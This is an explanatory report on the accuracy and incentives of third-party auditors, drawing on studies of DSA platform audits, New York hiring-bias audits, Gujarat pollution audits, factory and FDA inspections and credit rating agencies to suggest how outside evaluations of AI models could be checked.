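Even a positive opinion followed by a fine would not prove that the auditor had erred, because the company may have changed its service between the two examinations. For example, the Commission's preliminary findings against X predate the period that BDO audited, so if BDO had approved the advertising repository, X might have repaired it in the meantime.

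The auditor and the Commission may also read the law differently. When someone reports content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided. Suppose a platform sets a benchmark of seven days, and its auditor correctly finds that it nearly always meets it. If the Commission later decides that the law requires two days, the auditor measured correctly against a benchmark that was too generous. That is a serious failing if the auditor should have challenged the benchmark, but better measurement would not fix it. When the first auditors began work, nobody had settled what compliance with the duties on systemic risk required.

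The Commission's preliminary findings are also only accusations that a company can answer, and courts can review its final decisions. Many cases may end without a final decision. Meta contested a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made illegal content too hard to report, then agreed to cut the reporting process from between 11 and 20 clicks to no more than two. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that the Commission accepted this and closed that part of the case. Users will probably benefit, but the settlement leaves no final ruling to score an auditor against.

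### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the software. The audit's main result is the impact ratio, for which the law sets no minimum. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

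Calculating the ratio is much easier than judging a platform's systemic risks. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, so an independent repeat would expose most calculation errors, although it would not show whether the employer had supplied the right data.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the software or decided that the law did not apply. Published ratios could therefore rise from year to year simply because more employers withheld bad results.

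New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of that enforcement in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that the city had missed. If all 17 were real, the city missed about 94% of cases (17 of 18), but the rate could be lower because some potential cases may turn out to be lawful. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

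According to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding employers who did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. When a regulator with a miss rate this high finds no violation, that is weak evidence that an auditor was right.

The Comptroller's comparison checked whether city officials had noticed employers who seemed to be breaking the law. It did not check the paid auditors' work, so it does not show whether they calculated the impact ratios correctly or became more accurate from one year to the next.

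### Checking the positive opinions

The European audits have a similar gap. By January 2026, KPMG had counted 58 requests for information from the Commission, which had led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with commitments and one with the fine for X. If the other services each had about as many obligations as X, which had 75, the second round of audits alone covered roughly 1,700 obligations.

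The Commission also chooses cases because it suspects a breach. Even if it finished every investigation, the results would not show how often auditors wrongly approve a company, because nobody would have rechecked the opinions that raised no suspicion. Measuring that rate would require rechecking a random sample of positive opinions. About 200 in each round, or roughly one in seven, would be enough to detect a fall in wrong approvals from 20% to 10%. The rechecks could start with duties that have a clear factual answer, such as whether a repository contains every advertisement.

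A more direct comparison may come from Temu, a Chinese marketplace that had not published an audit by December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations within four months. According to Fakti.bg's *EC*, an independent auditor must check how Temu carries out the plan, and the Commission will then decide whether the changes reduce the risk. If the auditor gives a clear opinion first, it can be checked against the Commission's assessment of the same measures at nearly the same time.

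## Factory auditors and inspectors

Regulators seldom recheck a random sample of auditors' work, but Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) did so for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. At about half the plants, they also changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* suggests that the auditors could measure pollution well enough but often had stronger business reasons not to.

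### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator believed the audit reports were too inaccurate to use, so it gave most of them only a cursory review, despite strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act allows ten. The regulator could also disqualify an auditor who filed a false report.

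Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000. These prices were so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. From 2009 the researchers put 233 plants under a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. For each plant in the first group, they picked an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also had engineering colleges back-check a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen, but not when or where.

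In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, scaled it by how much that pollutant normally varied, and averaged the results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same. Averaging let an overstatement of one pollutant offset an understatement of another, so the scheme penalised bias more than carelessness. This was reasonable because bias was the main problem in this market.

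Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare both groups with the same independent measurements:

| Measure, last season of 2010 | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
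| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checked dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between audit and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old arrangement, 44% of back-checked readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16%. If the auditors raised no false alarms, they missed about 65% of violations. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about 14% under the new arrangement. If there were false alarms, both miss rates would be higher.

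The dust readings suggest that auditors arrived at these figures by writing down numbers that looked safe, because this was cheaper than taking samples. Poor measurement would scatter readings on both sides of the true value, but 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Auditors even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, even though this didn't benefit those plants.

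Plants may also have contributed to the gap. They knew audit dates in advance but not back-check dates, so they could have run their cleaning equipment harder for the auditor. Plants in both groups could do this, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it might account for some of the gap that remained under the new arrangement.

About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the most polluting plants had the most reason not to file. After adjusting for the kinds of plants that filed, the researchers estimated that the new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 19 percentage points, rather than 23.

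### The same firms, reporting differently

Duflo and colleagues tested whether the new arrangement worked by attracting better auditors. They compared readings from audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once, nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new arrangement than at plants that had hired the firm themselves. A lack of skill at measuring pollution would not explain this gap, because it would have affected the firm's readings about equally at both groups of plants.

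This comparison uses over 13,000 readings, but most had no back-check, so it shows what auditors reported and not how accurate they were. The researchers could measure accuracy directly with only 1,118 pairs of readings. In those pairs, the same firms also reported higher readings under the new arrangement, by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the back-check, but the p-value was 0.12. The larger comparison is still fairly persuasive because the plants under the new arrangement were no dirtier, so actual pollution cannot explain the higher readings.

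A firm with several teams might also have sent its best auditors to the plants where someone might check their work. That would not support the idea that these firms lacked skill, because it would mean they had good auditors and were using them at those plants.

A firm that switched entirely from the old arrangement to the new one would have appeared to improve enormously within a year. Its miss rate would have fallen, probably with little rise in false alarms, a pattern that normally indicates greater skill. Anyone who studied its track record without knowing that its payment and checking had changed could easily have attributed the improvement to experience.

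### What the plants did

Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

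The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's power or water, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for the worst polluters. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

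### Payment, choice and checking

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that none would have worked well alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but no checks could still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business, which would work against the back-checks. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked the result.

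The accuracy bonus began later than the other changes, so its effect is a little easier to separate from theirs. Reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Auditors probably didn't become more skilled that quickly, so the bonus probably made them report more honestly. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and something else could have changed at the start of the year.

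Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks improve accuracy even when the plant pays the auditor. When the colleges began back-checking plants under the old arrangement, auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at other plants under that arrangement, perhaps because they realised that someone could now check their work anywhere. A recent back-check made no difference at plants under the new arrangement, where auditors already expected checks.

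The effect of payment is easier to isolate in global supply chains, where clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and whether the brand or the factory paid. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

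That is a much smaller difference than the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that these factories sometimes paid for the audit but seldom controlled it, whereas Gujarat's plants did both. If so, the power to choose the auditor does more harm than the fee. The comparison is loose because nobody assigned payment at random in the supply-chain data and the studies measured different things. But it suggests that an AI evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, may have removed the smaller of two pressures, because the developer can still decide whether to give it access.

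Independence is also not enough to make an auditor accurate. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. These auditors worked for the brand, which wanted to know about problems that the factories wanted to hide. The nearest equivalent in AI is therefore a tester employed by a government or a large customer, rather than a developer's own safety team.

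### Experience and training

Supply-chain auditors report more violations as they gain experience. The estimates from Short and colleagues imply that a team reports roughly 20% more violations when its longest-serving member has been at the company for five years rather than one. The gain shrinks over time and disappears at around nine years. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn techniques on the job, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit.

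The company's courses in job skills, such as spotting falsified payrolls, also helped. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference.

These results do not prove that auditors learn. The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams and did not follow each auditor's own results over time, so the veterans' higher counts could come from selection, if weak auditors tend to leave the company. The researchers also counted reported violations without checking whether they were real, so a rise could include more false alarms.

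Research on government inspectors makes the second problem more serious. According to Short and colleagues, earlier studies found that new inspectors tend to report every small fault because they cannot yet judge which ones matter, and that government inspectors become less strict with experience. A veteran who reports fewer violations may therefore be lazy or have better judgment, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of violations alone.

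Still, auditors miss some violations. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified weeks earlier that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions, which prohibited both.

### Going back to the same factory

Experience at one site can have the opposite effect. Supply-chain audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. The tendency of factories to fix problems between audits probably does not explain the whole difference, because the analysis controlled for how many times each factory had already been audited. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of studies of many kinds of private auditors, lists a long relationship with the audited firm among the conditions that make auditors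 more lenient.

A 4% drop is small and ambiguous. George Ball, who studies product quality, points out in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that fewer violations may simply mean conditions have improved. He prefers to compare inspections with later product recalls, which are harder to manipulate.

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) compared 4,767 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of American medical device makers with 2,863 recalls over seven years. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, FDA investigators work for the government, so a wish for repeat business is unlikely to explain any loss of accuracy.

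In the study's simplest model, plants with a clean verdict had a recall rate about 34% lower than plants with the most serious verdict. Each further visit by the same investigator reduced this difference by between about a third and a half, depending on the version of the model. Ball told HealthExec (*Inspectors could reduce medical device recall rates by 20%*) that verdicts were highly predictive only on an investigator's first visit to a plant.

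Recalls also became more common after repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever the verdict. The recall rate was 21% higher after the second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third than after the first. The 57% figure is less certain because only 171 of the inspections were third visits.

Enno Siemsen, who co-wrote the study, has suggested that plants relax around a familiar investigator, which would produce this pattern. His explanation fits another result, in the study's online appendix, that returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to give the most serious verdict. If the plants had become worse but the verdicts had not become harsher, the investigators were probably missing more.

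The researchers found no sign that a plant's previous verdict affected whether an investigator returned, which counts against the alternative explanation that the FDA sent the same people back to the plants it was most worried about. The pattern was also much the same when they compared each investigator's repeat visits with that investigator's other visits, so it was not just due to weaker investigators making more repeat visits. But the FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may have had concerns that the data do not record.

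Consecutive visits by the same investigator seem to matter most. About 73% of repeat visits came directly after the same investigator's previous one, and each of these was associated with a recall rate roughly 22% higher. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the original investigator's return was associated with a rate about 40% lower. Perhaps knowledge of a plant is valuable as long as the plant expects someone else to inspect it too. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. That assumes the repeat visits caused the higher recall rates, which a study of this kind cannot establish.

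Rotating auditors does not solve the problem of plants paying them, though. Gujarat already made plants change their audit firm after three years, and the auditors still missed most violations. A new auditor who wanted the plant's business had the same reasons as the old one to please the plant.

### Does practice at other plants help?

Ball and colleagues also tested whether investigators' verdicts became more accurate as they inspected other plants. The investigators had done about 23 inspections elsewhere on average, but this experience made almost no difference to how well their verdicts predicted recalls.

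Practice did not make the investigators more accurate, which fits Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, since recalls give them slow and patchy feedback. A supply-chain auditor gets faster feedback on some skills, because a payroll search either turns up falsified wages or does not.

One result weakly suggests that general experience may have made inspections more useful. In a comparison of inspections by the same investigator, each additional inspection elsewhere was associated with a recall rate about 1% lower. Experienced investigators may have become better at getting plants to fix faults, even if their verdicts did not become better predictions. But the effect was close to zero in most other versions of the analysis, so it may not be real.

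### Which AI evaluations could someone repeat?

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two people could measure the same chimney ten days apart, with the same equipment, and expect similar results. Some AI evaluations can be repeated in the same way. If an evaluator runs a fixed set of tasks on a saved version of a model, another organisation can rerun a random 20% of them with the same tools and settings. The developer would have to keep that version available, and the second team would have to run each task several times to allow for chance, but neither is especially hard.

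Facts about the test itself are even easier to check. METR in effect did a back-check when it found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and it needed only the original responses. Testing Irregular's network connection would have been just as simple. Such checks would have quickly exposed evaluators who weren't doing the work they reported, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

Red-teaming is harder to repeat, because a second team can confirm a fault that the first team found but cannot be sure of finding everything the first team missed. But if the two teams work separately, their results give an estimate of the total. Suppose the first team finds eight faults, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's six, or about 67%. If those six are typical of all the model's faults, the model has about 12 (8 ÷ 0.67), and the first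 team missed four. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. However, both teams will tend to find the easier faults, so the real number is likely to be higher, and only a test with planted faults would show by how much.

A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but there is no similar way to check an opinion that a model's risk is low, and a second reviewer may make the same mistake as the first. The methods used in Gujarat are therefore a good way to catch AI auditors who misreport their measurements, but they help much less with auditors who honestly misjudge what their measurements mean. It is unclear how much of the inaccuracy in AI evaluation comes from misreporting. No study has found AI evaluators inventing results, and several evaluators have published findings that embarrassed a developer.

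The small number of evaluations is another obstacle. The 2026 count of system cards included about 166 evaluations by outside evaluators. Repeating a random fifth of those would give 33 back-checks. If one evaluation in ten contained a serious error that a repeat could reveal, the back-checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one, which might be enough to make evaluators careful. But if the error rate fell from 20% to 10% between two periods, an analyst with 33 back-checks from each period would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the change.

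Researchers could look for one sign of misreporting without repeating any tests. If evaluators were adjusting their results to suit developers, scores might cluster just below the level at which a developer has promised extra safeguards, as the dust readings clustered below the legal limit. Clustering alone would not prove dishonesty, because developers might deliberately stop just short of a threshold. Duflo and colleagues needed back-checks to rule out a similar explanation for the plants. Many AI thresholds are also too vague to compare scores with.

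### Assigning evaluators to developers

Central payment could be easier to apply to AI than random assignment. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that resembles the central pool in Gujarat, and it would be closer to the Gujarat experiment if it also paid for unannounced back-checks. The Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. Checking an AI evaluation could cost far more, since METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 of credits.

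Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and so many wanted to take part that the researchers had more capacity than they needed. AI has a handful of specialised evaluators, and SecureBio's tests for biological risk can't substitute for Apollo Research's tests for deception. A fund could assign evaluators at random within each specialty, but some specialties may have only one or two candidates.

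The plants also had to admit the auditor, because Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant that refused to submit an audit. Most AI developers could still turn away an evaluator, even one chosen at random.

AI evaluators also return repeatedly to the same developers. Twelve of Apollo Research's 16 listed assessments were of OpenAI models, and the FDA results give some reason to worry about such long runs. Replacing an evaluator each time would waste what it had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as a company's financial auditor does. Two evaluators with the same specialty could instead take turns, so each would keep its knowledge of the developer but know that the other would examine the next model.

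## Credit rating agencies

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch judge whether companies, governments and other borrowers will repay their debts. Like the plants in Gujarat, the borrowers pay to be judged. Unlike AI evaluators, the agencies have a long track record. They have published ratings of thousands of borrowers over many decades, and researchers can check which borrowers later defaulted (failed to pay what they owed).

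### How agencies sell ratings and researchers score them

S&P's scale runs from AAA for the safest debt down to D for default. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and a notch is one step on this finer scale. Debt rated BBB− or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. A better rating lets a borrower pay less interest. It also increases the number of potential buyers, because regulations bar some insurers and savings institutions from holding junk.

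Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that a company typically pays the rating agency a large fee when it issues a bond and a smaller one each year. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, so a rating for a $500 million bond could cost about $210,000. Investors see the rating for free. Agencies charged investors instead until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let one subscriber share a report with many others.

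A company cannot easily avoid a bad rating of an ordinary bond, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. But issuers of structured products (securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans) can withhold the data an agency needs for a rating, so they can give their business to whichever agency is most generous.

A credit rating doesn't give a probability of default, so researchers can't calculate a Brier score from it, but they can test whether ratings rank borrowers in the right order. The accuracy ratio, which measures this, is 1 if every borrower that defaulted had a lower rating than every borrower that didn't, and 0 if the order was no better than chance. Researchers can also test whether a grade corresponds to the same default rate across different types of debt. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011)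 reports a study of Moody's data in which 1.8% of corporate bonds rated A defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

An agency can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), which defends payment by borrowers, notes that even in the mortgage market of 2008, securities with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. That is compatible with the 27.2% figure, because the agencies could have ranked the securities correctly while rating nearly all of them too highly. Similarly, an AI evaluator could correctly judge which of two models is more dangerous but be wrong about whether either is safe.

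Rating agencies get feedback slowly. Becker and Milbourn note that many bonds receive their first rating 10 or even 20 years before they mature. Defaults are also rare. Only about 1% of the observations in their data are followed by a default three years later. Suppose 0.3% of companies rated investment-grade default within three years, and an agency becomes good enough at spotting them to halve that rate. A researcher would need about 15,600 companies in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The number needed in practice is higher, because defaults cluster in recessions.

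### When borrowers began to pay

Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In between, many bonds had a Moody's rating paid for by the borrower and an S&P rating paid for by investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

When investors paid S&P for ratings, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P started charging borrowers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise saved the average borrower roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

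A change in the economy would have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond, so it does not explain why S&P's ratings caught up with the other agency's. The study does not compare the ratings with later defaults, so it does not rule out that S&P was too strict before 1974. But S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers were weaker and so had more to gain from a higher rating. An agency correcting a general habit of strictness would probably have raised its other ratings too.

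In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) measured accuracy directly by comparing Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a smaller agency paid by its subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often and was slower to identify borrowers at risk of default. Some of the delay could be deliberate, because Moody's tries to avoid frequent changes, but it still lagged after the researchers allowed for this. Rapid Ratings also had better accuracy ratios, which means it ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately.

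This comparison involves only two companies, which may differ in their methods and staff as well as in who pays them. It shows that an agency not paid by borrowers could do better than Moody's, but not that Moody's would have done as well if it had changed who paid it. The best-known failures of the big agencies are even weaker evidence. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs investor-paid ratings* recounts that all three kept Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers at investment grade until days before they filed for bankruptcy. Critics picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how often the agencies miss a coming default.

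Investors who pay for ratings can also want inaccurate ones. The draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulated investors may welcome such upgrades because they can then hold riskier, higher-yielding bonds without setting aside more capital. The Progressive Policy Institute goes further and argues that ratings paid for by borrowers are less biased than the alternatives. Its evidence that mortgage ratings were in the right order does not establish this. Still, Fazeli's result suggests that making users pay would not remove all pressure on evaluators. A customer who had already decided to buy an AI system might likewise prefer an evaluator who approved it.

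### A third agency enters

Politicians and regulators have often called for more competition among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn studied the effects of such competition by looking at the growth of Fitch, long a much smaller agency than Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved in industries with more and less competition.

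Where Fitch's share grew by 14 percentage points, companies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 notches, which is equivalent to one company in five gaining a notch. The estimate falls to one in nine when the researchers compare each company with itself over time, and to one in 17 for ratings of individual bonds. The rise was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a better rating.

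The ratings also became worse at explaining differences in bonds' market yields and at distinguishing companies that later defaulted from those that didn't. In one version of the analysis, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Figures from company accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that companies there were not unusually opaque and that their defaults were not already harder to predict. The rise in ratings also persisted when Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual share with a prediction based only on its 1995 position. They conclude that competition probably weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputation, since a good reputation is worth less when rivals take more of the future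 business.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) questioned whether Fitch's growth was independent of conditions in each industry and re-examined the relationship in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, so the causal claim remains in dispute. Evidence from government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that ratings by Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which a second agency's arrival made ratings more informative. A second evaluator may well help because it can contradict the first, but a fourth or fifth competing for business from the same few AI developers would not necessarily make the group more accurate.

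### When a reputation is worth protecting

Agencies have long said that they cannot afford to flatter clients, because investors would stop trusting them and borrowers would then stop paying. A simplified case shows when this is true. Suppose an agency earns the same fee income every year for as long as investors trust it. It can make a one-time gain by giving a rating that is too favourable. With probability p, investors find out within the year, and the agency loses all its future income. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. The future income is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1−δ), times the yearly fee, so honesty pays only if

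one-time gain < p × δ/(1−δ) × yearly fee

With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, future income is worth nine years' fees and the limit is 0.45 of a year's fee. The agency should refuse any smaller reward for a flattering rating and, if it cares only about money, accept any larger one. Less likely, slower or milder punishment lowers the limit:

| Assumption changed | Largest gain the agency would refuse, in years' fees |
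|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Investors find out with probability 1% instead of 5% | 0.09 |
| Investors find out ten years later | 0.16 |
| Exposure costs a fifth of future income instead of all of it | 0.09 |

If all three changes apply, the limit is below 1% of a year's fee. These figures are invented, but conditions in the ratings business resemble the lower rows. Bonds take years to fail, and an honest rating that proves wrong through bad luck looks much like a flattering one. Agencies also seem to keep some of their business after being exposed. Treasury & Risk reported in 2011 that Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominated the ratings market, three years after the crisis that made their errors widely known. Irregular's clients also stayed with it.

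Each client's share of total fees also matters. If an agency has 100 equal clients, keeping one for a year is worth 0.01 of its yearly fees, far below the limit of 0.45. For an evaluator with three equal clients, keeping one is worth 0.33 over one year and about 0.63 over two. A small AI evaluator could therefore be more tempted than Moody's is with an ordinary company, even if both care equally about their reputation.

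In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modeled whether reputation could have kept agencies honest about structured products. In their model, it does so only if the agency earns enough from other work, because that income is also at risk if investors lose trust. An agency whose income comes mainly from rating complex products will sometimes be too lax. They therefore proposed that a central platform, rather than the issuer, should choose and pay the agency, similar to the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat.

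Reputation also depends on the people who use the judgments. As Becker and Milbourn describe it, a 2012 model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro predicts more inflated ratings when more investors take ratings at face value, because those investors will pay for a security without asking whether the agency was lenient. Competition makes matters worse in this model because an issuer can get several ratings and publish the best. Readers of system cards may be in a similar position, since few could tell a demanding evaluation from a lenient one.

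The temptation also changes with the economy. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2013) models an agency whose fees, risk of exposure and staffing costs vary over time. In a boom, current fees are high, few defaults expose bad ratings, and banks compete for the best analysts. The model therefore predicts that ratings are least accurate in booms. In the simplified case, if this year's fee is three times the normal level and returns to normal next year, the limit falls from 0.45 to 0.15 of this year's fee. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007.

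Some evidence favours the agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite an earlier study, covering 1997 to 2002, that found reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley use a model to argue that reputation keeps ratings sound even when borrowers pay for them, and that regulation that relies on ratings is the bigger problem. A regulation that requires an investment-grade rating creates demand for that rating whether or not anyone believes it. Likewise, if a law required AI developers to obtain a favourable opinion from an auditor, some would want the opinion more than the information in it.

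### Analysts who leave for their clients

A rating analyst may care more about their next job than about the agency's reputation. Investment banks often hire rating analysts and pay them much more. The banks also arrange structured products and sell them to investors, so an analyst may be rating the work of a future employer. An ambitious analyst could try to win a job at a bank by doing it favours or by showing skill.

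Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, tested whether credit analysts favoured the companies they rated and later joined. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and measured how the gap changed before the analyst moved. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated ratings of other companies. The inflated ratings also became less informative when judged against market measures of credit quality, which makes it less likely that the analysts were acting on favourable information about their future employers.

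In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of structured products between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of them later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated. Kempf measured an analyst's error by how far Moody's later had to correct the rating. A separate team at Moody's made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their own errors. She compared analysts who rated similar products at the same time, which kept task difficulty roughly constant.

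Banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues was 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious underwriter, an increase of 5.5 percentage points over an implied baseline of about 7%. The pattern held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses instead of Moody's corrections.

That could mean only that banks recognise talent, so Kempf also tested whether the same analyst became more accurate when their job prospects improved. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff. She also used the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security, since their contacts could help an analyst find a job. A one standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. This assumes that the hiring changes and departures affected accuracy only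 through job prospects. But because Kempf compared analysts with themselves, weak analysts leaving cannot explain the improvement. The most likely explanation is more effort, since the hope of a better job could make analysts work more carefully long before they gained much knowledge from experience.

Kempf also found evidence of favours. Optimism about a particular bank's deals improved an analyst's chance of being hired by that bank, though optimism did not improve the overall chance of moving to a bank. According to ProMarket, analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

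The two studies can both be right because one isolates ratings of the future employer and the other mainly measures an analyst's overall accuracy. For example, an analyst might rate deals from ten banks with an average error of 1 notch for each bank. Hoping for a job at one of them, the analyst works harder and cuts the error to 0.6 notches for the other nine, but inflates the hoped-for employer's ratings, raising the error there to 1.5 notches. The average error across all ten banks still falls by 31%, to 0.69 notches. The studies also cover different securities and job moves. Cornaggia and colleagues looked mostly at analysts hired by companies they had rated, and Kempf at analysts hired by banks that had underwritten the deals they rated.

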